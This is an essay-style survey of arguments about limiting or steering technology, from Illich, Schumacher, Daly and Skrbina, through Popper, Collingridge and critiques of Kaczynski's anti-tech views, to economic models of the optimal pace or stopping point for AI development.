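Illich concluded that the law should cap the speed of vehicles. He claimed that once any public transport went faster than 15 miles an hour, equality declined and people had less time. He usually put the limit at about the speed of a bicycle, though he also imagined a good transport system with a top speed of 25, which would still take a traveller round the world in less than forty days. He claimed to know only the limit's order of magnitude, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. But he offered very little evidence that these harms start at 15 miles an hour rather than 40.

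He did not want to abolish motors, which could carry the sick, the old and the lazy. He defined a country as underequipped if it cannot give every citizen a bicycle, and as overindustrialised if the transport industry dominates its social life. He called the level between these two "technological maturity", an optimum well above the technology of the Middle Ages.

He thought better management could not replace the limit. He said an industry has a "radical monopoly" when it becomes the main way of meeting a need that people used to meet for themselves, as cars do when nobody can walk to work any more. Free and rapid public transport for all would make passengers equal, but none of them could get anywhere without it. He therefore cared little who owned an industry or how efficiently it used fuel. Even clean, unlimited energy would not have changed his mind, because he believed that high energy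 use damages social relations before it damages the environment.

Illich wanted citizens, not experts, to set the limit. Research can show roughly where a threshold lies, he argued, but only a political community can decide how much hurry and inequality it will put up with. He wanted citizens to use ordinary legislation and lawsuits against corporations, and he saw nothing in most constitutions to stop a parliament from passing upper limits on productivity or efficiency. He feared a bureaucracy that would set every limit just short of disaster and manage people so that they could endure it. A speed limit suits his purpose because a police officer can check it from the roadside without knowing anything else about the driver.

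### Schumacher's hundred-pound workplace

E. F. Schumacher was for many years the chief economic adviser to Britain's National Coal Board. In *Small Is Beautiful* (1973) he measured the level of technology by what it costs to equip one worker. He called the traditional tools of a poor country a "£1-technology" and the machinery of a rich one a "£1,000-technology", using the figures symbolically. He argued that a poor country that buys the expensive machinery destroys traditional jobs faster than it can create modern ones. He proposed a £100-technology in between, much more productive than the traditional tools and much cheaper than the modern machinery.

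A country with £1 million to invest can equip 1,000 workers at £1,000 each or 10,000 at £100 each. The economist Nicholas Kaldor argued that the most modern machines produce more for each pound of capital as well as for each worker. If so, the 1,000 would produce more than the 10,000, and the country would have more to invest the following year. Schumacher replied that an unemployed person produces nothing, and that planners should first make sure everybody produces something. Which of them is right depends on the industry, because small plants may be able to match a modern brickworks but would find it hard to match a modern steelworks.

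Schumacher suggested that in rich countries, a workplace for one worker should cost no more on average than a capable industrial worker earns in a year. He thought that if it cost much more, wealth and power would become concentrated among a few people. Because this rule ties the limit to wages, it permits more elaborate technology as wages rise. A society could therefore follow it without ever settling at one level of technology.

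Schumacher relied much less on compulsion than Illich did. Governments and aid agencies would decide what to finance, and engineers would design equipment that villages could afford and repair. He helped found the Intermediate Technology Development Group in 1966 to do that work. Nobody would have to forbid the £1,000 machine, so people could still buy one once they had saved enough. His proposal is a good guide to where a poor country might start, but it is much less useful for deciding where any country should stop.

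### Daly's optimal scale

Herman Daly, an American economist who later worked at the World Bank, put the idea of a best level in its most exact form. By the scale of an economy he meant the flow of materials and energy that it takes from nature and returns as waste. Let *B*(*S*) be the total benefit people get from an economy of scale *S*, and *C*(*S*) the total cost, including lost forests, pollution and lost leisure. The optimal scale *Q* is the one at which

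*B*′(*Q*) = *C*′(*Q*)

where the prime mark means the change caused by one small further step. People meet their most urgent needs first, so the benefit of each step falls. They also use up the least valuable parts of nature first, if they are sensible, so the cost of each step rises. Below *Q*, growth brings more than it costs. Above *Q*, it costs more than it brings, and Daly called it "uneconomic growth".

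Suppose the extra benefit from growth at scale *S* is 12 − *S* and the extra cost is 2*S*, in the same units. These are equal at a scale of 4, where total benefits exceed total costs by 24. Growth from 4 to 5 adds 7.5 in benefits and 9 in costs, so the surplus falls to 22.5. It reaches zero only at a scale of 8, twice the best scale. People in an economy that is too large may therefore be right that growth has done them more good than harm overall, even though more growth would make them worse off.

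Applying the condition requires measuring both sides in the same units. Daly and the theologian John Cobb tried this in 1989 with an index that subtracted environmental and social costs from consumption. For the United States, the index levelled off in the 1970s and then declined, while output per person kept rising. The economist Eric Neumayer later argued that the gap between the index and output came largely from how such indices value resource depletion and long-term environmental damage. Under other reasonable assumptions the gap shrinks or vanishes, so the index is weak evidence that the US economy had passed its best size.

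Daly's limit applies to resource use rather than to technology. Cleaner methods reduce the damage from growth and so raise the optimal scale of the economy, and he welcomed improvements in knowledge and quality that used no more resources. An economy could stay at his optimum and invent faster than before. By making resources scarcer, the cap would encourage inventions that save them, but it would do little to prevent a nerve gas or a dangerous computer program that needed few materials. Other economists have since built models of an optimal stopping point for technology itself.

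In *Steady-State Economics* (1977), Daly proposed that the government set a yearly quota for the extraction of each important resource and auction the extraction rights. Officials would need to watch only mines, wells and ports, and could let the market determine who used the resources and for what. He compared the cap to the load line on a ship's hull. Sailors can spread the cargo evenly, but too much of it will still sink the ship.

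### Skrbina's century of retreat

Skrbina (2010) would stop at a far lower level than the other three. In *A Revolutionary for Our Times*, he argued that the ancient Greeks built one of history's greatest societies with very basic tools, and that a good life "requires almost nothing at all".

Skrbina has more trouble explaining why people should stop at 1200, because two of his own arguments support earlier dates. He told Hsu that Athens in 500 BC had simple machine tools and four or five metals, and that this was enough for everything a culture could reasonably need, which would make 1200 more advanced than necessary. He also argues that evolution fitted people for life as hunter-gatherers, and when his hosts mentioned the harm early farming did to people's bodies, he granted that even 1200 might not be low enough.

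The costs are also much larger than Skrbina's phrase "relatively benign" suggests. Hsu asked about a child who dies of whooping cough at five. Skrbina called the balance of gains and losses an open question and put the burden of proof on people who want to press ahead. By his figures, about 400 million people were alive in 1200, compared with nearly 8 billion in 2019. To return to the earlier number within his hundred years, the world's population would have to halve about every 23 years. Modern seeds and knowledge of hygiene would let simple tools support more people than they did in 1200, but the retreat would be humane only if those tools could support a great many more.

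Skrbina wants governments to set the level together, through a rough worldwide consensus and perhaps an agreement at the United Nations. Each country would withdraw at its own pace. As in nuclear disarmament, countries would go step by step, check each other's progress and penalise any that refused. He does not trust public opinion to choose the goal. When Hsu's co-host said that most people would not want to live a thousand years ago, Skrbina replied that the masses tend not to understand the issue. This distrust is hard to reconcile with his plan, since the same people and their descendants would have to keep to the agreement for a century.

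### Reaching the level and staying there

All four writers describe the level better than they explain how to reach and keep it. Kaczynski aimed his reply at this gap, but it is wider for some writers than for others.

Skrbina's hosts on Hsu's podcast objected that if Europe gave up advanced technology and China did not, China would control a growing share of the world's wealth. They added that enforcement might itself need advanced technology. Without satellites, nobody could see whether a small group in North Korea was building missiles. The inspectors could give up their equipment last, but until then they would be the only people with modern weapons, and everyone else would have to trust them. Capping AI at a chosen capability would be easier in this one respect, because inspectors could still use every other modern tool.

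Skrbina's best reply is that countries which press ahead will be the first to suffer from their own inventions. That is possible, but they may conquer their neighbours first. He conceded to Hsu that it would probably take a near catastrophe, with perhaps millions of deaths, to make people act. Yet in his 2010 introduction he had warned that it would be far too late to wait until the crisis was obvious to all. His plan therefore depends on a disaster that is bad enough to convince governments but still leaves them time to act.

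Daly had a better answer to competition between countries. He proposed tariffs on goods from countries that did not count their environmental costs, so that a country with a cap would not lose its industry to one without. A large importer could probably defend a cap this way, though tariffs would not protect it from a military threat. His quotas could also start near existing rates of extraction and tighten slowly, which would give people time to adapt but would also give every later government a chance to loosen the quotas in a recession.

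Schumacher could argue that his proposal did not require anyone's consent. A village can adopt a better plough without a treaty, and people may freely choose modest equipment if somebody designs it well. Some communities, such as the Amish, do hold to a chosen level of technology, but they live inside a larger state that defends them.

Illich admitted he thought it "highly improbable" that people would accept limits to growth without a catastrophe. But he expected growth to break down soon, and thought that people could lose faith in their institutions almost overnight, as they had in the Church before the Reformation. Groups that had already worked out what limits they wanted could then use the law to get them. He cited China as proof that a country can suddenly turn a major institution around, because it had trained a million villagers as part-time health workers, the "barefoot doctors".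 He wondered whether the change would last. The scheme ended in the 1980s, when China broke up the rural communes that had paid for it.

In the transport essay, Illich also answered the argument that low-powered societies lose to high-powered ones. He wrote that in Vietnam a "hyperindustrialized army" had failed to overcome a people organised around the speed of the bicycle. The example is weakened by North Vietnam's Soviet missiles and Chinese supplies, but it does show that the side with more machines can lose a war far from home. Illich still expected the Vietnamese to industrialise after their victory, and they did.

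Illich's most useful reply is that a community does not have to find the right level before it acts. He expected limits to be temporary agreements on specific things, which people would keep adjusting as their interests and opinions clashed. A town that tries a speed limit of 15 miles an hour and finds it too slow can change it to 20. The method suits traffic, where a mistake does little harm and everyone can see it. It suits an engineered plague much less well, because a town that set that limit too high might not survive to lower it.

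## The case for steering without knowing the optimum

Several writers have argued that people can handle much larger matters the way Illich's town handles its speed limit. They think a society can stop looking for an ideal level of technology as long as it can still correct its mistakes.

### Removing one evil at a time

The philosopher Karl Popper made the general argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He contrasted the holistic social engineer, who rebuilds all of society to fit a plan, with the piecemeal engineer, who looks for the worst existing evil, such as mass unemployment, changes an institution to reduce it, and watches what happens.

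Popper pointed out that people who disagree about the ideal society can often agree that hunger or disease is bad. People can also see what a change did if they make it on its own, but not if they change everything at once. A planner who tries to remake all of society needs so much power that people become afraid to complain, so he doesn't hear about his mistakes.

Popper also argued that no society can predict its own future, because the future depends partly on discoveries that nobody has made yet. He concluded that people should take small steps. Kaczynski later reached much the same view about prediction through a different argument, but he concluded that people cannot steer their society at all.

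In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that nobody can solve a complicated problem by ranking every value, listing every policy and choosing the best. He defended what officials already do, which is to compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, and expect to return to the problem later. Officials can often agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. In Lindblom's example, liberals in Congress supported more old-age insurance to strengthen welfare, while conservatives supported it to weaken the unions' demands for private pensions. Similarly, someone who fears unemployment and someone who fears accidents could support the same licence for driverless lorries.

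Yehezkel Dror, another political scientist, objected in 1964 that this method works only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and if problems and remedies stay much the same from year to year. A new technology can easily break these conditions. Lindblom later replied that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy faster than an occasional large one. His reply addresses the complaint that small steps are too slow, but not the risk that a single step can be disastrous.

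Kaczynski gave a reason to expect more such steps. In his letter of 12 October 2004, he wrote that early humans could not foresee the consequences of their actions either, but their limited powers limited the harm their mistakes could do. As technology becomes more powerful, even well-meant mistakes do more damage. A step that looks small in a law or a budget, such as permission for one experiment, may therefore have very large effects.

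### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. Leaded petrol is an example. When American companies began selling it in 1923, they could fairly easily have chosen another additive, but scientists who warned of slow poisoning had little evidence. By the time the evidence was strong, refineries and engines depended on lead. The United States took about twenty years to remove it from fuel for road vehicles, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021.

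Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not expect to solve the problem. That usually means choosing small units that are quick to build and keeping alternatives in use.

Suppose a city can build a rigid water-treatment plant for £100 million or an adaptable one for £120 million. If the process turns out to be harmful, the city will have to spend £200 million to replace the rigid plant, but only £20 million to alter the adaptable one. If *p* is the chance of harm, the expected costs in millions of pounds are:

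Rigid plant: 100 + 200*p*

Adaptable plant: 120 + 20*p*

These are equal when *p* is one-ninth, so the adaptable plant is the better choice if the chance of harm is above about 11 per cent. The city can make this choice without knowing what the ideal plant is, or even what the harm would be. Collingridge doubted that people could put reliable numbers on such chances, but here they only need to judge whether the chance is above one in nine.

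The adaptable plant costs more at the start, which a city can usually afford. A company or an army with a strong rival may not be able to, so Kaczynski's argument from competition applies here too. Other technologies have effects that cannot be reversed. In March 2005 Kaczynski gave the example of the hybrid "killer bees" that escaped from a South American research facility. They spread over much of the continent and into the United States and killed hundreds of people, and all efforts to stop them failed. Collingridge would advise avoiding such experiments, or doing them only where nothing can escape. That is sensible, but it means setting a limit before anyone has a mistake to learn from.

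### Unplugging a system to learn from it

People who want to correct a technology also need to know how much already depends on it. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner proposed finding out by taking technological systems apart, which he called "epistemological Luddism". The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines. In Winner's account, the Luddites asked whether a machine improved the product and whether it improved the work. He wanted to ask the same questions without smashing machines, and he ruled out anything that would endanger life or safety.

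In Winner's version, a group would agree to do without the car, the television or the telephone for a time. They would observe the resulting habits and discomforts, then decide whether to take the device back and on what terms. A school or business could disconnect part of its equipment in the same way. Winner expected some chaos and wanted people to treat it as evidence. In his light switch analogy, Kaczynski did not consider switching a technology off temporarily.

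A short trial can mislead people, though. A family that gives up its car for a month still lives in a town built for cars. The family will learn how hard it is to give up a car there, but not how people would live in a town that had never depended on cars. The safety rule also protects the systems people depend on most, such as a hospital's electricity supply. Winner himself strained this rule when he suggested that the most important experiment would be to stop repairing large systems, including water supply and sewers, as they broke down.

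Like Collingridge, Winner wanted technologies that people could change later, and he also wanted non-experts to be able to understand them. But he admitted that his proposals had "overtones of utopianism and unreality". He also argued that the decision to use a technology at all matters far more than the rules for using it. If he was right, much regulation comes too late, because governments mostly write rules for things people have already adopted. His argument does not count against delaying or refusing a technology.

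### Choosing what comes first

In 2002 Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). Their protective technologies include safer versions of a dangerous technology, defences against it and substitutes for it.

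Suppose engineered viruses will become easy to make in ten years and a good defence will be ready in fifteen. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent in each of the five years between, the total chance is

1 − 0.98⁵ = about 10 per cent

If people shorten the gap to two years, it falls to about 4 per cent. They can do this by bringing the defence forward three years or delaying the viruses by three years, and neither requires a view on how much biotechnology the world should eventually have. Bringing the defence forward is usually easier, because a country can do that without its rivals' consent.

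Steering is difficult because the same research often serves both defence and attack. Someone who studies how a virus might escape a vaccine also learns how to make a worse virus. A defence can even increase the danger. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country with a good shield might feel safe enough to strike first. People who choose the order of inventions therefore have to understand how rivals will respond, which is much harder than sorting technologies into safe and dangerous ones.

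### Whether an unusable answer is useless

Popper, Lindblom and Collingridge could all agree with Kaczynski that looking for an optimal level of technology is pointless, but they would deny that this leaves only a choice between continuing the system and destroying it. Kaczynski's reasoning about the optimum is also open to question, because an answer could be useful even if nobody has the means to apply it.

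In a letter of 29 August 2004, four months before he wrote about the light switch, Kaczynski proposed the nomadic hunting-and-gathering society as a "social ideal". He did not think a collapse would plausibly lead to a worldwide return to hunting and gathering, because people would plant crops wherever soil and climate allowed. But he thought the ideal was still worth having because it would inspire people and discourage compromise. So by his own account, a level of technology can be useful as an ideal even if the world will not reach it.

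In *Utopophobia* (2020), the philosopher David Estlund argues that a standard of justice can be correct even if people will never live up to it. A man who dumps his rubbish by the road cannot excuse himself by saying that he is too selfish to stop. Likewise, if people could hold technology at a better level but never will, the fault may be in the people and not in the standard. Estlund adds that understanding can be worth having even if it has no practical use, as in some parts of mathematics.

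Estlund gives philosophers a good reason to keep asking about the optimum, but he does not show what a government could do with the answer. He therefore only partly answers Kaczynski, who said that a conclusion about the optimum would be useless, not that it would be false. Kaczynski would not have cared much about understanding for its own sake either, since he told Skrbina that he had little interest in philosophical questions.

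In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist Amartya Sen points out that people can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the highest mountain. Similarly, a government can judge that one pesticide rule is better than another without knowing the ideal amount of chemistry. Sen's point supports Kaczynski's view that people can do without the optimum. But it also means that they lose little by doing so, because they can still ask which pesticide rule is better as long as they have some choice among them.

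Even someone who can only leave Kaczynski's switch on or turn it off has to compare the levels of technology that would result. Kaczynski did so at length. He predicted how people would feed themselves after a collapse, collected reports that hunter-gatherers suffered little stress, and argued that medieval peasants may have had more of the freedom that matters than people have today. If he had concluded that life at those levels was worse than life with advanced technology, he would have had no reason to prefer turning the switch off. So judgements about levels of technology are useful even on his view, although nobody would need to identify the best level.

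### When a step in the right direction makes things worse

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that moving an economy toward an optimum by steps can leave people worse off, even as it meets more of the conditions for that optimum. If the economy cannot meet one condition, it may do better to depart from the others as well.

Suppose a country needs 100 units of electricity and gets half from coal and half from nuclear power. Each unit from coal does 20 units of harm, and each unit from nuclear power does 1. Ideally the country would use neither, but it cannot yet build enough harmless power stations to replace either source, so if it closes one kind of plant, it must use more of the other.

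| Policy | Coal | Nuclear | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 50 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Close the nuclear plants | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Close the coal plants | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ideal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ideal includes neither nuclear nor coal plants, but closing the nuclear plants nearly doubles the harm, while closing the coal plants removes about nine-tenths of it. Someone who knew only the ideal therefore could not tell which plants to close.

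Estlund uses the term "fallacy of approximation" for the belief that closer to the ideal must be better. Sen makes the same point with wine. A person who likes red wine better than white may like either better than a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red than white is. A middle level of technology could likewise be worse than either a higher or a lower one. For example, if a country retreating towards the tools of 1200 gave up antibiotics before air travel, it could have epidemics spread by air travel without the medicines to treat them.

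This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to approach an ideal gradually, and it also affects piecemeal reformers. If the public complains more about reactors than about coal smoke, a reformer who attacks the evil that people notice most may close the wrong plants. To avoid this, the reformer must foresee that coal will replace the lost nuclear power. The theorem shows only that people have to check each partial step, not that such steps usually do harm. A collapse could go wrong in the same way, because it might remove the organisations that look after nuclear reactors and chemical works while leaving the dangerous materials behind.

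### A car on a hillside

To check a step, people have to predict what it will do. In the first chapter of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski (2020) argued that nobody can do this well enough to control how a society develops. He granted that economists can predict some immediate effects of a change in interest rates, but thought that long-term predictions are seldom reliable if they are at all specific.

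He gave several reasons. One is complexity. By an estimate that Kaczynski cites, planners would need to handle about sixty trillion simultaneous equations to calculate rational prices for the American economy. Another is chaos, in which tiny differences at the start soon become large ones. He illustrated it with a formula that produces each number in a sequence from the one before:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *A* × *x*ₙ × (1 − *x*ₙ)

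When *A* is 3.7, starting values of 0.400 and 0.401 give 0.888 and 0.889 after one step, but about 0.73 and 0.49 after fourteen. Forecasting a few more steps ahead requires knowing the starting number to another decimal place. He argued that a society could not escape this problem by building better computers, because the computers would be part of the society and would make it harder to predict.

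Chaos is a better argument against forecasting than against steering. With the same formula, a sequence that starts at exactly 1 − 1/3.7, or about 0.73, stays there forever. Any slight error eventually drives it away, but a small correction at each step can keep it close. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control chaotic systems with small, well-timed adjustments. Their result means that chaos alone does not make steering impossible, though it does not prove that people can steer a society, which is far more complicated than a one-line formula.

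Kaczynski anticipated this reply and compared society to a car rolling down a rough hillside. Nobody can predict the path of an empty car, but a driver who sees a little way ahead may avoid the worst bumps. He argued that society has no such driver because people disagree about where to go. He quoted Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1890 that history emerges from conflicts among many wills as something "that no one wanted".

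Kaczynski also thought that leaders control much less than outsiders suppose. President Franklin Roosevelt complained that changing the US Navy was like punching a feather bed until he was exhausted, only to find it just as it was before. In 1069 the Chinese emperor Shenzong gave the reformer Wang Anshi full power to carry out his ideas. Opposition drove Wang from office for good by 1076, and in the years after the emperor died in 1085, officials undid or drastically revised most of the reforms. Kaczynski added that even a ruler with complete control would eventually die, and the next one would probably steer in a different direction.

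These are strong objections to the idea of one driver with one destination. They are weaker against Lindblom, who did not expect people to agree on a destination. He thought policy could improve through the same conflict among many wills that Engels described, as long as people who suffer from a policy can make trouble for those who run it. Complaints can still change a result that nobody planned. But this depends on who has power, since future generations and people in other countries often cannot make enough trouble.

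Kaczynski's historical cases are more mixed than he suggested. The American ban on alcohol cut drinking by about 60 or 70 per cent, but it also enriched organised crime and corrupted public institutions. Kaczynski counted it as a failure of control. It was a bad policy, but Americans recognised the mistake and repealed the constitutional amendment in 1933, after fourteen years. This is the kind of correction Popper hoped for, although it did not get rid of the gangs. Solon's reforms in Athens support Kaczynski better. Solon abolished a form of serfdom in the sixth century BC, and landowners who then lacked workers turned to foreign slaves. Athens became a slave society, and nobody corrected this for centuries.

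A list of failures also cannot show how often reforms fail, because Kaczynski chose the cases. He set a demanding standard, too, by judging a reform on whether its long-term consequences for society as a whole were the ones the reformers wanted. By that measure, a safety rule that prevented accidents for fifty years could still count as a failure if it had an unwelcome effect on politics. He made a good case that nobody can choose a level of technology for a whole society and hold it there for centuries, but a much weaker one that people cannot correct particular harms.

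### Whether the same argument defeats a revolution

Kaczynski argued that revolutionaries could succeed even if nobody can steer a society, because they would only have to break the existing order, which is easier than designing a new one. *Industrial Society and Its Future* has a section headed "Revolution is Easier than Reform", and *Anti-Tech Revolution* later added that people can generally be more confident in predicting that something will fail than that it will work.

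Simón Bolívar, one of his own examples, led the revolutions that ended Spanish rule in much of South America, but could not establish the stable governments he wanted. Shortly before his death, Bolívar wrote that whoever serves a revolution "plows the sea". He still brought down the old order, so the claim that nobody can steer a society does not by itself rule out a planned revolution.

Kaczynski's argument also required life after a successful break to be better than it would have been under the system. In the 2007 preface, he admitted that a collapse would be a disaster, but argued that it would avert a greater one. To know that, someone would have to compare two long futures for the whole world, including how many people would die in each. Kaczynski himself said that people can seldom make forecasts of this kind. He could reply that his prediction was general enough to be reliable, but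 whether one disaster is smaller than another depends on specifics. The revolutions he discussed also offer little guidance, because they overthrew governments but left technology in place, and in Russia the revolutionaries later expanded it.

If stopping something is easier than designing something, reformers benefit too. A government that forbids a weapon or closes a dangerous plant does not need to design a new society either. Kaczynski would have answered that somebody has to keep enforcing a ban, while a collapse would last without any upkeep. In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, he insisted that a movement to transform society should choose an irreversible goal, because he expected any movement that gained great power to become corrupt and stop defending what it had achieved. Collingridge instead advised people to avoid irreversible choices, because they might turn out to be wrong. Anyone who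 shares Kaczynski's doubts about long-range forecasts has good reason to follow Collingridge, since nobody could undo the collapse if the forecast behind it proved wrong.

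## Calculating a best speed or stopping point

An economist can calculate an exact best level or speed for a technology after assuming what people value and how dangerous the technology is. Daly set out a condition for the best size of an economy. Several writers have since done the same for AI, where the danger is a catastrophe that might kill everyone. Their answers range from stopping at once to continuing for decades. Their calculations use the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet.

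### How long to keep going

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) when people should continue the rapid development of AI and when they should stop. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* but brings a hazard rate *d*. Society chooses how long, *T*, to run it. If people survive, they enjoy the higher consumption for ever. Let *u*(*c*) be the welfare a person gets from a year at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. Society wants to make this as large as possible:

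e^(−*dT*) × *u*(*c*)

The first factor is the chance of surviving, which falls as *T* rises, while *c* grows. Running the AI slightly longer costs *d* × *u*(*c*), because everyone might die, and gains *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), because survivors will consume more. The best time to stop is when the two are equal, which gives

*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g*/*d*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones's working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) puts it at about six for the United States today, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. If *g* is 10 per cent and *d* is 1 per cent, the right side is 10. People should therefore stop when they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

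How soon that happens depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption, which economists measure with a number called *γ* (gamma). When *γ* is 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. If today's consumption counts as 1, then *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, and the value of a year of life is also 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4:

*T* = 4 ÷ 0.10 = 40 years

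Chance of survival = e^(−0.01 × 40) = about 67 per cent

People would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to raise consumption 55-fold. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before. Then *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*, and the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 per cent. That takes about 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. Jones gives the same figures. He treats all the growth and all the danger as arriving at once, so the "years" measure an amount of AI use, not calendar time.

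The table adds two more hazard rates to the two that Jones used.

| Hazard rate per year | Log utility: best *T* | Log utility: total risk | *γ* = 2: best *T* | *γ* = 2: total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years | 50% | 11 years | 5% |
| 1% | 40 years | 33% | 4.5 years | 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years | 10% | 0.9 years | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a hazard rate of 2 per cent, *g*/*d* is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not run the AI at all, whereas at 1 per cent they should run it for 40 years under log utility. Jones calls both rates "completely made up". Making the AI safer can also increase the total risk people should accept. If the hazard rate falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the best plan under log utility is to run the AI for so much longer that the chance of extinction rises to one in two.

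The rule gives an optimum between stopping at once and never stopping only if life becomes more valuable, relative to consumption, as people get richer. That condition fails when *γ* is below 1. If *γ* is one-half and the hazard rate is 2 per cent, expected welfare dips slightly over the first five years or so, then climbs without limit, even though the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. After 100 years people would have a 14 per cent chance of being alive, and expected welfare would be almost seven times its present level. By this standard they should never stop. Jones finds such conclusions unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a *γ* above 1.

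In a second model, he asked how large a one-time risk of death people should accept to adopt AI. With *γ* at 2, they should accept up to 4.9 per cent to raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. Even infinite consumption overnight would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent, because welfare is already 6 and could never rise above 7. But if AI raised growth to 10 per cent and also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, they should accept 29 per cent. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does, so they can justify a much larger risk.

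### Waiting to see what goes wrong

In Jones's model, people know the hazard rate from the start. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast people should adopt a technology if they learn over time whether it is harmful.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a technology is harmful, and that if it is, the harm has a 10 per cent chance of becoming apparent each year. After ten years with no sign of harm, the chance that the technology is harmful has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after twenty years to about 3 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman concluded that people should start slowly and speed up as they gain confidence.

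They also found that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A better technology is worth more, but waiting a year loses just one year's benefit. If people adopt too early, some may be unable to give the technology up after the harm appears, and the damage could keep growing for as long as the technology improves. Faster improvement makes that damage much larger.

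All this assumes that people learn by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replied that they may learn only by using AI, in which case faster adoption will generally reveal the harms sooner. He is probably right about harms that people can notice and fix, such as biased hiring software, but his argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it. Small trials would help with many of the dangers in between, as Collingridge would have advised.

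### Why going faster can be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slowing down in response to a dangerous technology usually makes a catastrophe more likely in the long run. In their first model, the hazard rate depends on the technology people have at the time, so the long-run risk depends on how long they spend at each dangerous stage.

Suppose people must pass through a stage at which the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, and that later technology will make them safe. If they take 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is 39 per cent. If they go twice as fast, it is 22 per cent. If they stop partway through, catastrophe is eventually certain. If later technology will never make them safe, their chance of surviving for ever is zero at any speed.

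The argument is strongest for people who are already in danger and care about the very distant future. If people have not yet entered the dangerous stage and face a hazard rate of only 0.1 per cent a year, they could stay where they are for 500 years before their total risk reached the 39 per cent they would face by going through that stage. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries could sensibly prefer to stop.

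Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that people become willing to pay for safety as they get richer, because they value life more and extra consumption less. Danger may therefore rise at first and then fall, as pollution has in many rich countries. People in Jones's model also value life more as they get richer, but the only precaution they can take is to stop. If they could spend money on protection instead, they might have reason to continue.

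The two authors also describe a case in which speed is harmful because protection improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast the dangerous technology develops. With one set of numbers that fits their formula, the chance of long-term survival is 14 per cent if the technology grows slowly and zero if it grows quickly, because protection never catches up. They accept that speeding up vaccines while holding back the tools for making new pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the speed of everything. Their case for acceleration therefore applies mainly to technology as a whole, which hardly anyone can speed up evenly.

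Developing new technology can also be dangerous in itself, for example when an experiment goes wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and the danger from technology already in use state risk. If speed doesn't affect how dangerous each experiment is, going faster doesn't change the total transition risk, though stopping avoids the risk from the remaining experiments. If rushing makes experiments more dangerous, there may be a best speed between stopping and going as fast as possible.

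Suppose people take *s* steps a year. The technology in use brings a hazard of *h* a year, and moving forward brings a hazard of *k* × *s*² a year. The danger per step is then

(*h* + *ks*²)/*s* = *h*/*s* + *ks*

The risk per step is lowest when *s* is the square root of *h*/*k*. If *h* is 1 per cent and *k* is 0.25 per cent, the safest speed is two steps a year, with a risk of 1 per cent per step. Halving or doubling that speed raises the risk to 1.25 per cent. If *h* were zero, slower would always be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner wrote of the safest growth rate that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive" (December 2025 version, reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). They added in the abstract that the rate "may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025). It may also be lower than the present rate, and nobody has measured *h* or *k* well enough to tell.

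### The deaths that a delay allows

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts those deaths as a cost of waiting. He considers only the interests of people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Their life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy as long as

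(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

That figure compares launching now with never launching. If people can wait while researchers make AI safer, the best time to launch is usually later. Let *m*₀ be today's yearly death rate of 1/40, *m*₁ the later rate of 1/1,400, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

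(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

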